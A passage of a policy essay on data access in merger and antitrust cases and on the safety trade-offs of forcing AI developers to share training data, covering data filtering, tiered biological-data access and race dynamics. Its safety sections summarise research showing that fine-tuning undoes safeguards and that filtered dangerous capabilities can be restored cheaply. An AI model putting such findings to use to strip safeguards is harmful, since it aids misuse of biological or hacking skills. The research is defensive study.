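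The two sides settled in 2018. CoreLogic accepted a three-year extension of the licence and more precise duties, including a detailed plan for transferring the data. National Mortgage News' *FTC rules CoreLogic didn't comply with 2014 RealtyTrac agreement* reports that the extension took the licence to March 2022 and that RealtyTrac, by then called Attom, was pleased.

Two appraisers' associations wanted a five-year extension. In its *Commission Discussion of Public Comments* (2018), the FTC replied that three years were enough because RealtyTrac had already entered the market. It also decided not to ask a court for a fine, which it cannot impose itself. RealtyTrac's entry is some evidence that the remedy eventually worked, though the FTC was defending its own order. The extension roughly made up for the time RealtyTrac had spent with incomplete data, but it could not bring back customers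 who had gone elsewhere.

RealtyTrac had never seen DataQuick's full dataset, so it could not easily tell what was missing. Google's competitors will be in the same position when they receive search data. This strengthens DuckDuckGo's complaint that no outside auditor checks Google's filters. The FTC had a monitor from the start, and he still had to hire a technical assistant and draw up a plan to work out what CoreLogic had to provide.

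FactSet and Capital IQ depended on Thomson Reuters for a limited period while they learned to collect the data themselves, whereas RealtyTrac depended on CoreLogic for years. A one-off copy of the data with temporary support therefore seems safer than a long licence, as long as the recipient can collect new data. A small search engine mostly cannot collect new data because it has too few users.

### Facebook/WhatsApp: plenty of data elsewhere

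In the large technology mergers that the European Commission reviewed, the data was mostly a by-product of a service, and the Commission mainly asked whether rivals could get comparable data. Bristows' *Big Data?* notes that the Commission asked this about Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick. It asked again when Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014.

If Facebook bought WhatsApp, it might use data about WhatsApp's users to target advertisements on its social network. The European Commission (2014) approved the deal without conditions because advertisers would still have enough alternatives. It added that a large amount of user data valuable for advertising was outside Facebook's exclusive control.

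That answer is weaker than it sounds, because even with a lot of data available elsewhere, any one rival might be unable to assemble a set as useful as Facebook's. The Commission also considered the data mainly as a tool for advertising, whereas the LSE Media Policy Project's *European Commission approves Facebook/WhatsApp deal* (2014) pointed to its role in improving the social network itself, where Facebook had fewer competitors.

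During the review, Facebook told the Commission that it would be unable to link its accounts to WhatsApp's. WhatsApp changed its privacy policy in 2016 and began sharing user data with Facebook. The next year the European Commission (2017) fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. The approval stood because the Commission had reasoned that the deal would be harmless even if Facebook used the data. The consumer group BEUC welcomed the fine but, in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017), regretted the failure to deal with concerns about consumers' data.

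### Microsoft/LinkedIn: data for machine learning

Microsoft's 2016 purchase of LinkedIn raised a question much closer to today's disputes over training data. Microsoft sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to track customers and sales. According to the European Commission's *Mergers* release, the Commission examined whether Microsoft could deny competitors the full LinkedIn database and so stop them from developing advanced features, including through machine learning.

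The Commission concluded that competitors did not need LinkedIn's full database, because it was only one of many possible sources. Competitors had also never had access to all of it, so the deal could not take that access away. According to the National Law Review, LinkedIn licensed a sales product that contained only part of its data.

The Commission was not worried about the companies combining their data for advertising either. Both had a small presence in online advertising, they did not compete closely, and neither made its data available to others for that purpose. The conditions the Commission attached to its approval dealt instead with LinkedIn's position among professional social networks.

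This reasoning fits merger law, but it leaves a gap because a company that has always kept its data private can pass the whole dataset to a new owner without cutting anyone off. How much a company needs a particular dataset also depends on the product. Sales software can draw on many sources, whereas hiQ's services for employers relied heavily on LinkedIn's public profiles. About five months after the Commission approved the merger, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop collecting those profiles, and the decision on sales software did not help hiQ.

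### Apple/Shazam: finding a rival's customers

Shazam is an app that identifies a song from a short recording. It also collected information about which other apps some users had on their phones, which could be used to identify Spotify users. When Apple agreed to buy Shazam, the Commission feared that Apple would use this information to persuade rivals' customers to switch to Apple Music. Bristows observes that this case was about particular competitors losing existing customers, whereas earlier cases had been more concerned with newcomers.

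The Commission looked at four features of the data, as Wolters Kluwer's *Apple/Shazam* describes:

- **Variety:** how many different things the data recorded about each user.
- **Velocity:** how quickly new data arrived.
- **Volume:** how much data there was.
- **Value:** how useful the data was for the purpose in question.

The European Commission approved Apple's acquisition of Shazam in 2018 without conditions. The Commission's *Mergers* release states that Shazam's data was not unique and that competitors could still use similar databases. Looking for similar databases is more careful than pointing to a large amount of data elsewhere, because a rival could have millions of records that are too old or too simple to be useful. The Commission also found that Apple could not harm other music services much by restricting their access to Shazam, since few people reached those services through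 the app.

Competition Policy International (2018) gives two further reasons from the decision. Music streaming was growing quickly, and several companies could already target keen music listeners. Apple had also said it would change Shazam on other companies' operating systems so that Apple would receive the information about a user's streaming service only if that service agreed.

The Commission did not make that plan a binding condition, which seems risky after Facebook's misleading statements about WhatsApp. The risk was smaller here because the Commission had other good reasons to approve the deal. But when a company's promise matters to the outcome, making it binding puts very little burden on a company that intends to keep it.

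### Google/Fitbit: one dataset and several answers

The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020. This is the most useful of these cases because the Commission examined several uses of the same data and reached different conclusions about them. Fitbit's devices recorded data such as steps, heart rate and sleep.

The strongest concern was advertising. Google already dominated search advertising, and health data could have helped it target ads more accurately. The Commission accepted that advertisers might benefit at first. But it thought competitors would find it harder to enter and grow, and that Google would then probably raise prices and innovate less.

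The European Commission did not think Fitbit's data would do much to strengthen Google's position in web search, where Google's share was above 90% in almost every country in the European Economic Area. Fitbit data such as heart rates could be useful for search, but click-and-query data mattered significantly more, and Google already had far more of that than anyone else.

For digital healthcare, the Commission asked other makers of wearable devices for details of their data. These companies collected about as much data as Fitbit, with similar frequency and variety. Health data was also available from smartphones, exercise apps such as Strava, electronic health records and companies that gather health data from many people and sell access to it. Google's documents also showed that Fitbit's data was not a central reason for the purchase. The Commission therefore did not expect harm from combining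 the two companies' data in healthcare.

Health and fitness apps from other companies also used Fitbit data, with users' permission, through an API. Google could have cut off that access, which raised the question of input foreclosure.

The European Commission (2020) describes the conditions Google offered to settle the concerns. For ten years, Google must not use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising. It must keep this data in a "data silo", separate from its advertising data. Google also promised to keep the API open to other companies without charge, subject to users' consent. According to Fortune (2020), the Commission can extend the advertising ban for up to ten more years because of Google's entrenched position.

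The silo works in the opposite way to the Thomson remedy. It stops Google from using the data for advertising and gives rivals nothing. This avoids the privacy problems of sharing heart-rate records, and it should prevent the harm to advertising markets if Google obeys. But European users can choose whether other Google services may use their Fitbit data, so the silo would not stop Google from training a health model on the records of those who agree.

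### What critics think the test misses

The Commission usually approved these deals if rivals had comparable data from elsewhere. Critics argue that this test looks at each market too narrowly. Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit* says the Commission missed a chance to follow a 2019 expert report, which recommended looking at a large platform's whole ecosystem when it buys a small company in a related market. The Fitbit deal involved watches, operating systems, apps, advertising and healthcare, and could add a little to Google's position in each but a lot in total. Radsch similarly argues that several kinds of data can matter in combination even if each is replaceable by itself.

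The objection is reasonable, but an authority would need a way to measure the combined effect. Otherwise it could block almost any purchase by a large company. Google argued in the Fitbit case that making better products with data that rivals lack should count as a benefit of the merger. That argument is good where strong competitors remain, but much weaker in search advertising, where Google had so few that customers might not keep the benefit for long.

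The test also protects large rivals better than it protects newcomers. Apple and Samsung had health data comparable to Fitbit's because they had sold millions of devices. A start-up with a good idea for a health app had no such data, and could use theirs only if users or the companies agreed to share it.

Stucke and Ezrachi report that many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underestimated how a few companies come to dominate digital markets. An authority can check what data rivals have today, but it has to guess whether a data feedback loop will leave them behind in five years. Barnett thinks authorities now make the opposite mistake and act on harms that may never occur. He points out that Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable until the iPhone and Android phones arrived. His example is a fair warning about long-term predictions, although Google has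 kept its lead in search.

Privacy groups have a different complaint. When the Commission approved the Fitbit deal, Privacy International said the deal would further strengthen Google's capacity "to exploit our data", as Fortune reported. The Commission holds that other laws are better suited to protecting privacy. That division of work is right, but it means a merger can pass the comparable-data test even if users strongly object to the new owner having their records.

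### Scale AI and Cursor

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the training-data supplier Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Meta reportedly bought non-voting shares, and American law generally does not require advance notice of such purchases.

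This differs from ordinary input foreclosure because the customers left by choice. A laboratory that commissions training data reveals what it is working on. If it orders thousands of difficult chemistry tasks, for example, the supplier can guess what the laboratory's next model is meant to do. Google had little reason to let a company part-owned by Meta see such orders. EU merger guidelines treat access to competitors' confidential information as a separate concern from foreclosure.

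The deal removed an independent supplier, but the result of the comparable-data test is fairly reassuring. Surge, Mercor and many smaller companies sell similar work, and the experts who write the tasks can move between suppliers. Meta's models have not pulled ahead since then either. A series of such deals would be a greater danger. If each leading developer bought a supplier, newcomers would have no independent supplier to buy from, and an authority that reviewed each purchase separately might approve them all.

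SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor, completed in August 2026, raises the combination theory instead. Cursor's records of how programmers respond to a model's suggestions now belong to the same group as SpaceXAI's Grok models. Cursor had no reason to sell those records to competing model developers. They never had the records, just as competitors never had LinkedIn's full database, so the deal probably did not take an important input away from them.

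An authority would also have to ask how much of the combination required a merger, since Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together, which companies can do under a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI collect comparable records from their own coding tools, and Grok 4.6 had no clear lead over their models. A new coding company has neither the records nor the users, but that was also true before SpaceX bought Cursor.

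## What compulsory access would mean for safety and proliferation

A court or regulator could order Cursor to share its records with new coding companies. This would help those companies compete, but it would also create more copies of the records for someone to steal. Some training data teaches models dangerous skills along with useful ones, so sharing it could lead to proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors, including ones who would misuse them. How much an access order would add to proliferation depends mainly on what the order covers.

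### What an order could cover

| Covered by the order | Capability it passes on | Whether anyone can take it back | Who a leak would hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Little, because most of it is public | Only the private part, before it leaks | Copyright owners and people named in the text |
| User logs | Better search, or a product that fits its users better | The files, but not secrets that strangers have read | Users |
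| Post-training data | A lot per item, for particular skills | The files, but not skills that models have learned | The owner and, for dangerous skills, the public |
| Model outputs | Much of the model's way of solving problems, through distillation | Hardly at all once another model has trained on them | The owner and, for dangerous skills, the public |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do | Not after a leak | The public and the owner |

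A judge can order a handful of approved companies to delete their copies of the data. Removing what their models have already learned from it is much harder, and after a public leak the judge would not know whom to order. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward.

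User logs are mainly a privacy problem. Google's click records reveal a lot about people but contain very little information on how to make a weapon. Logs of coding sessions are riskier because they can contain passwords and descriptions of flaws that a customer has not fixed yet. A hacker could use those directly, without training a model.

Post-training data transfers more capability for its size. The 1,000 worked solutions in the *s1* experiment nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest, and a set that small fits on a memory stick. Weights transfer the most, since the recipient gets the finished model without paying to train it. Neither of the orders against Google covers its models, but a regulator that found data sharing did little for competition might order access to models too.

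### Filtering dangerous text out of pre-training

Developers can remove some dangerous material before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text, and others got a filtered version.

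The filter had two stages. First, a program looked for words from a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on risky biological topics. More than 90% of the text passed this check. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which ones dealt with dangerous subjects. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main collection. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

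O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which serve as a safe proxy for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so they removed the questions that models could guess correctly without reading them. On the harder of the test's two versions, where models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

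The more important test was whether someone could teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

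Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs only about $50 in computing. The data is the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the team behind the biology questions spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which also covered other subjects, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

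An attacker would want the collection of documents that a developer filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld that collection. An order to hand over "all training data" should therefore cover the filtered set and exclude whatever the developer removed. This gives only partial protection, because the removed documents came from public collections and an attacker could still find most of them there, though not already sorted.

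The study has other limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions if a person or a search tool gave it a relevant document. A second method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but no defence worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given relevant documents. The models were also small, and knowing facts about viruses is far from being able to make one. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

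Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Without the filter, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtering cut this improvement to about a third of its size but did not reduce the improvement for other proteins. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

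Someone who had the removed sequences could restore the largest model's performance for $47 to $79. A filter therefore protects an open-weight model only while the removed data is hard to get. The sequences in this experiment are easy to get because they came from a public database.

### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because the knowledge needed to attack software is much the same as the knowledge needed to write and defend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with dangerous skills that models might pick up from harmless data.

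*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at hacking during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

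| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves about four in five and is far better than Kimi K3. Most of the skill evidently came from something Moonshot did not remove, probably general coding ability.

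*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's modest stated goal, which was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. By its own figures, the company met that goal, since DeepSeek's open model already did better. But the cuts took nothing away from hackers, who could download DeepSeek's model instead. Hackers could also try to train the skill back into Kimi K3.1 Pro, though this would cost far more than retraining the small models in the biology experiments because Kimi has about three trillion parameters.

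These results imply that removing hacking records from a shared dataset would not stop the recipient's model from learning to hack, if the recipient trains it on enough ordinary code. But sharing those records by mistake might not add much to the model's hacking ability. In Moonshot's test, they added 9.5 points to a strong model's score. They could help a weaker model more, but nobody has measured this.

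### Tiered access to risky biological data

In biology, researchers have proposed controlling the data itself. More than 100 of them endorsed the idea after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, brought the proposal to readers of *Science*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out its five levels:

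| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and avoid detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
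| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the detailed rules, which would bind private companies as well as universities. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for a virus causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

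The proposal covers only new data. That is realistic, because risky data "can't be recalled" once it reaches the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) puts it. But the cheap attack on filtered protein models would still work with sequences that are already public. The levels also rest on the assumption that data about what a virus does is more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from a virus's sequence how well it will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if this works generally.

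Other proposals put the controls elsewhere. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing the worst content from pre-training and opening the next tier to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, though it says nobody has systematically built such a verification system for AI in biology. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, wants tiers for the AI tools instead of the data.

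Tiers could also widen access. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections, and proposes managed access to help both innovation and security. A secure environment open to every qualified company would provide some of the access that competition lawyers seek through the essential facilities doctrine. It would also suit biology, where data is a bottleneck. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) notes, in its summary of a National Academies report, that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences.

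### The argument that sharing would speed up a race

Some people worry more about the number of developers than about any one dataset. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the general argument in 2013 with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

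An access order could reduce safety testing by shortening the leading developer's head start. Suppose a cautious developer is six months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend four months testing a new model. If sharing its data cuts the lead to three months, the developer has to shorten the tests or let a less careful rival release first. Sharing would also enable more companies to build a dangerous model, and any one of them could carelessly release it.

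Bloomfield and colleagues make a related argument about biological data. Because computing power and programming skill are now widely available, they think controls on data may be among the most effective ways to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. But they propose restricting only a narrow set of records and do not argue against access orders in general.

### The argument that concentrated control is dangerous too

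Tse and colleagues stress the opposite danger. They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the question. They argue that open weights spread the ability to build, check and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies. Outside researchers can look for flaws that a developer missed or hid, and they need the weights for some research on how models work internally. Tse and colleagues accept that open release makes misuse harder to prevent.

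Moonshot adds that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody has checked for years. Writing on competition, Radsch also worries about a few companies controlling AI, as do Vipra and Korinek, though more for economic and political reasons than for safety.

Filtering training data can itself concentrate power. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods developers use to remove dangerous text can also be used to suppress information that a government or company dislikes. Someone who filters a public dataset could shape other developers' models without their knowledge. Outsiders could detect such misuse more easily if they could see what a developer had removed. This is an argument for letting trusted researchers inspect the removed text while keeping it from attackers.

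### Testing both arguments

Both arguments assume that lack of access to the data holds rivals back. If it doesn't, sharing the data will neither speed up a race nor loosen a few companies' control. The effect of compulsory access therefore depends on the kind of data.

Both arguments are weak for pre-training text. Open-weight developers already match the leaders' earlier results within a year without Google's or Meta's private data. An order to share that text would probably shorten the delay very little, because a lack of computing power and skill would still hold these developers back. For the same reason, it would do little to break up the market. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra teams also add less danger where skill matters a lot, as it seems to in pre-training.

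For search logs, the concentration argument for compulsory access is stronger than the proliferation argument against it. Access could help small search engines with rare queries, and better search results are not a dangerous capability in themselves. The serious objection to sharing the logs is the risk to users' privacy.

The effect of sharing post-training data is harder to judge. Rich rivals can buy expert tasks, so an access order would mostly help developers that cannot afford them. Those developers might include a small safety-minded company but would also include careless ones, and the tasks could cover hacking. User feedback might improve a rival's product without giving it dangerous capabilities, though nobody has measured this well.

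Both arguments are strong for scarce biological data and for weights. Good data on viruses could help a company that lacks it build a much better vaccine tool, but it could also help someone with worse intentions build a harmful one. An order to share weights would remove most of the leader's advantage at once, including the time it might have spent on testing.

People who want access for safety reasons often need less than a competitor does. A researcher checking whether a model trained on dangerous text has to examine the data, but does not have to take a copy or build a rival model. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so that others could study what models learn from the text that was removed. A right for researchers to inspect data under supervision would give much of the safety benefit without adding developers to the race.

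A safety-minded company, by contrast, does want to compete. It would benefit from an order only if data were its main problem, and it would still have to pay for computing. An order also cannot easily favour such a company. Security and investment plans are fairly easy to check, but a judge would struggle to tell which applicant was likely to be careful with a powerful model in three years' time.

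### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility screen | Known bad actors and sham companies getting the data | Some genuine newcomers miss out |
| Limit on use | Honest recipients using the data for something riskier | Records and separate models, and breaches are hard to spot |
| Secure environment | Most copying and theft | Expensive computing, and less freedom to use the results |
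| Audit | Careless storage, and misuse that leaves traces | A fixed cost that weighs most on small companies |
| Excluding hazardous records | Anyone learning from those records | Lost research value, mistakes and disputes over what is hazardous |

The American and EU orders against Google both require applicants to be screened, which stops obvious impostors, but hackers can still break into an approved company. Each approved company is another place the data could leak from. If each of ten recipients had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such leak that year would be about 18%.

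Limits on use are hard to enforce. A company with a reputation to protect will probably obey the EU's ban on training general-purpose models with Google's search data. But if a company broke the rule, an inspector could not easily find the records by examining its model. Limits on use therefore work best together with audits of how the company trained the model.

A yearly audit may not find a leak until months after it happened. The European Commission can order extra audits of search companies if it has concerns, and it will review all of its safeguards every two years. Audits are also a heavier burden for small companies. A €100,000 audit would take 5% of the revenue of a company that brings in €2 million a year, but a negligible share of Microsoft's.

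Secure environments offer the strongest protection against leaks. Bloomfield and colleagues describe environments in which approved users send their programs to the data and someone checks the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already does this with health records. The owner or operator can also limit downloads and plant fake records that trigger an alarm when somebody opens them. The EU's search order gives weaker protection because the data leaves Google.

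Nobody has shown that a secure environment works for training large AI models, which would take a great deal of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build one, with usage fees to help run it, so that small laboratories can afford to comply. They would also stop people from taking out the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. A university could still publish what it learned, but a company could sell its model only if the environment also ran it for customers, so this restriction would suit research much better than competition.

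Excluding hazardous records is the only one of these measures that still works after a leak, because the leaked data doesn't contain them. It takes few resources for narrow subjects such as dangerous virology, but is much less effective for hacking, as Moonshot found. It can also hinder legitimate users. A vaccine developer, for example, may need the excluded records, and a secure environment is the better choice for those.

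No single combination of safeguards suits every kind of data. For search logs, screening, limits on use and audits seem reasonable once Google has removed identifying details. Dangerous biological records should stay in a secure environment. These measures don't suit model weights well, because one theft would give away the whole model.

### The effect on collecting and cleaning data

The effect on incentives depends largely on the price of access. Suppose a company spends $1 million collecting medical data, and each copy costs $10,000 to prepare. If five rivals pay only for their copies, each gets the data for $10,000, and next time every company will wait for another to collect it. If all six companies share the cost of collection equally, each pays about $167,000 plus the cost of any copy. This preserves more of the incentive to collect data, but a small company may not be able to afford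 its share.

The European Commission thinks Google will keep its incentive to innovate, because it shares only part of its data and none of its algorithms. The Commission also lets Google charge an extra margin if it shows that its own revenue from the data no longer covers the cost of collecting it. Such a shortfall is unlikely for search, but the same rule would be essential for data that a company pays experts to produce.

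Filtering dangerous text out of training data costs so little that a duty to share the data would probably not discourage developers from doing it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Working out what to remove costs more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on filtering as expensive and error-prone, with slow results. If one developer did that work well and shared the cleaned text, others could avoid repeating it.

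The effect of sharing text cleaned for quality may depend on a company's size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that quality filtering matters less as computing power grows, at least in ordinary pre-training with no further training afterwards. If that holds, a rich developer would lose little by sharing its cleaned text, and a small developer short of computing power would gain the most.

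A rule that lets owners exclude hazardous records also gives them an excuse to share less. Google's first privacy rules left out the most useful queries, and an AI developer could label its most valuable data dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules and a neutral body to decide which biological data needs protection. An access order would need both for any records the data's owner withheld. It would also need someone other than the owner or its competitors to check a sample of those records.
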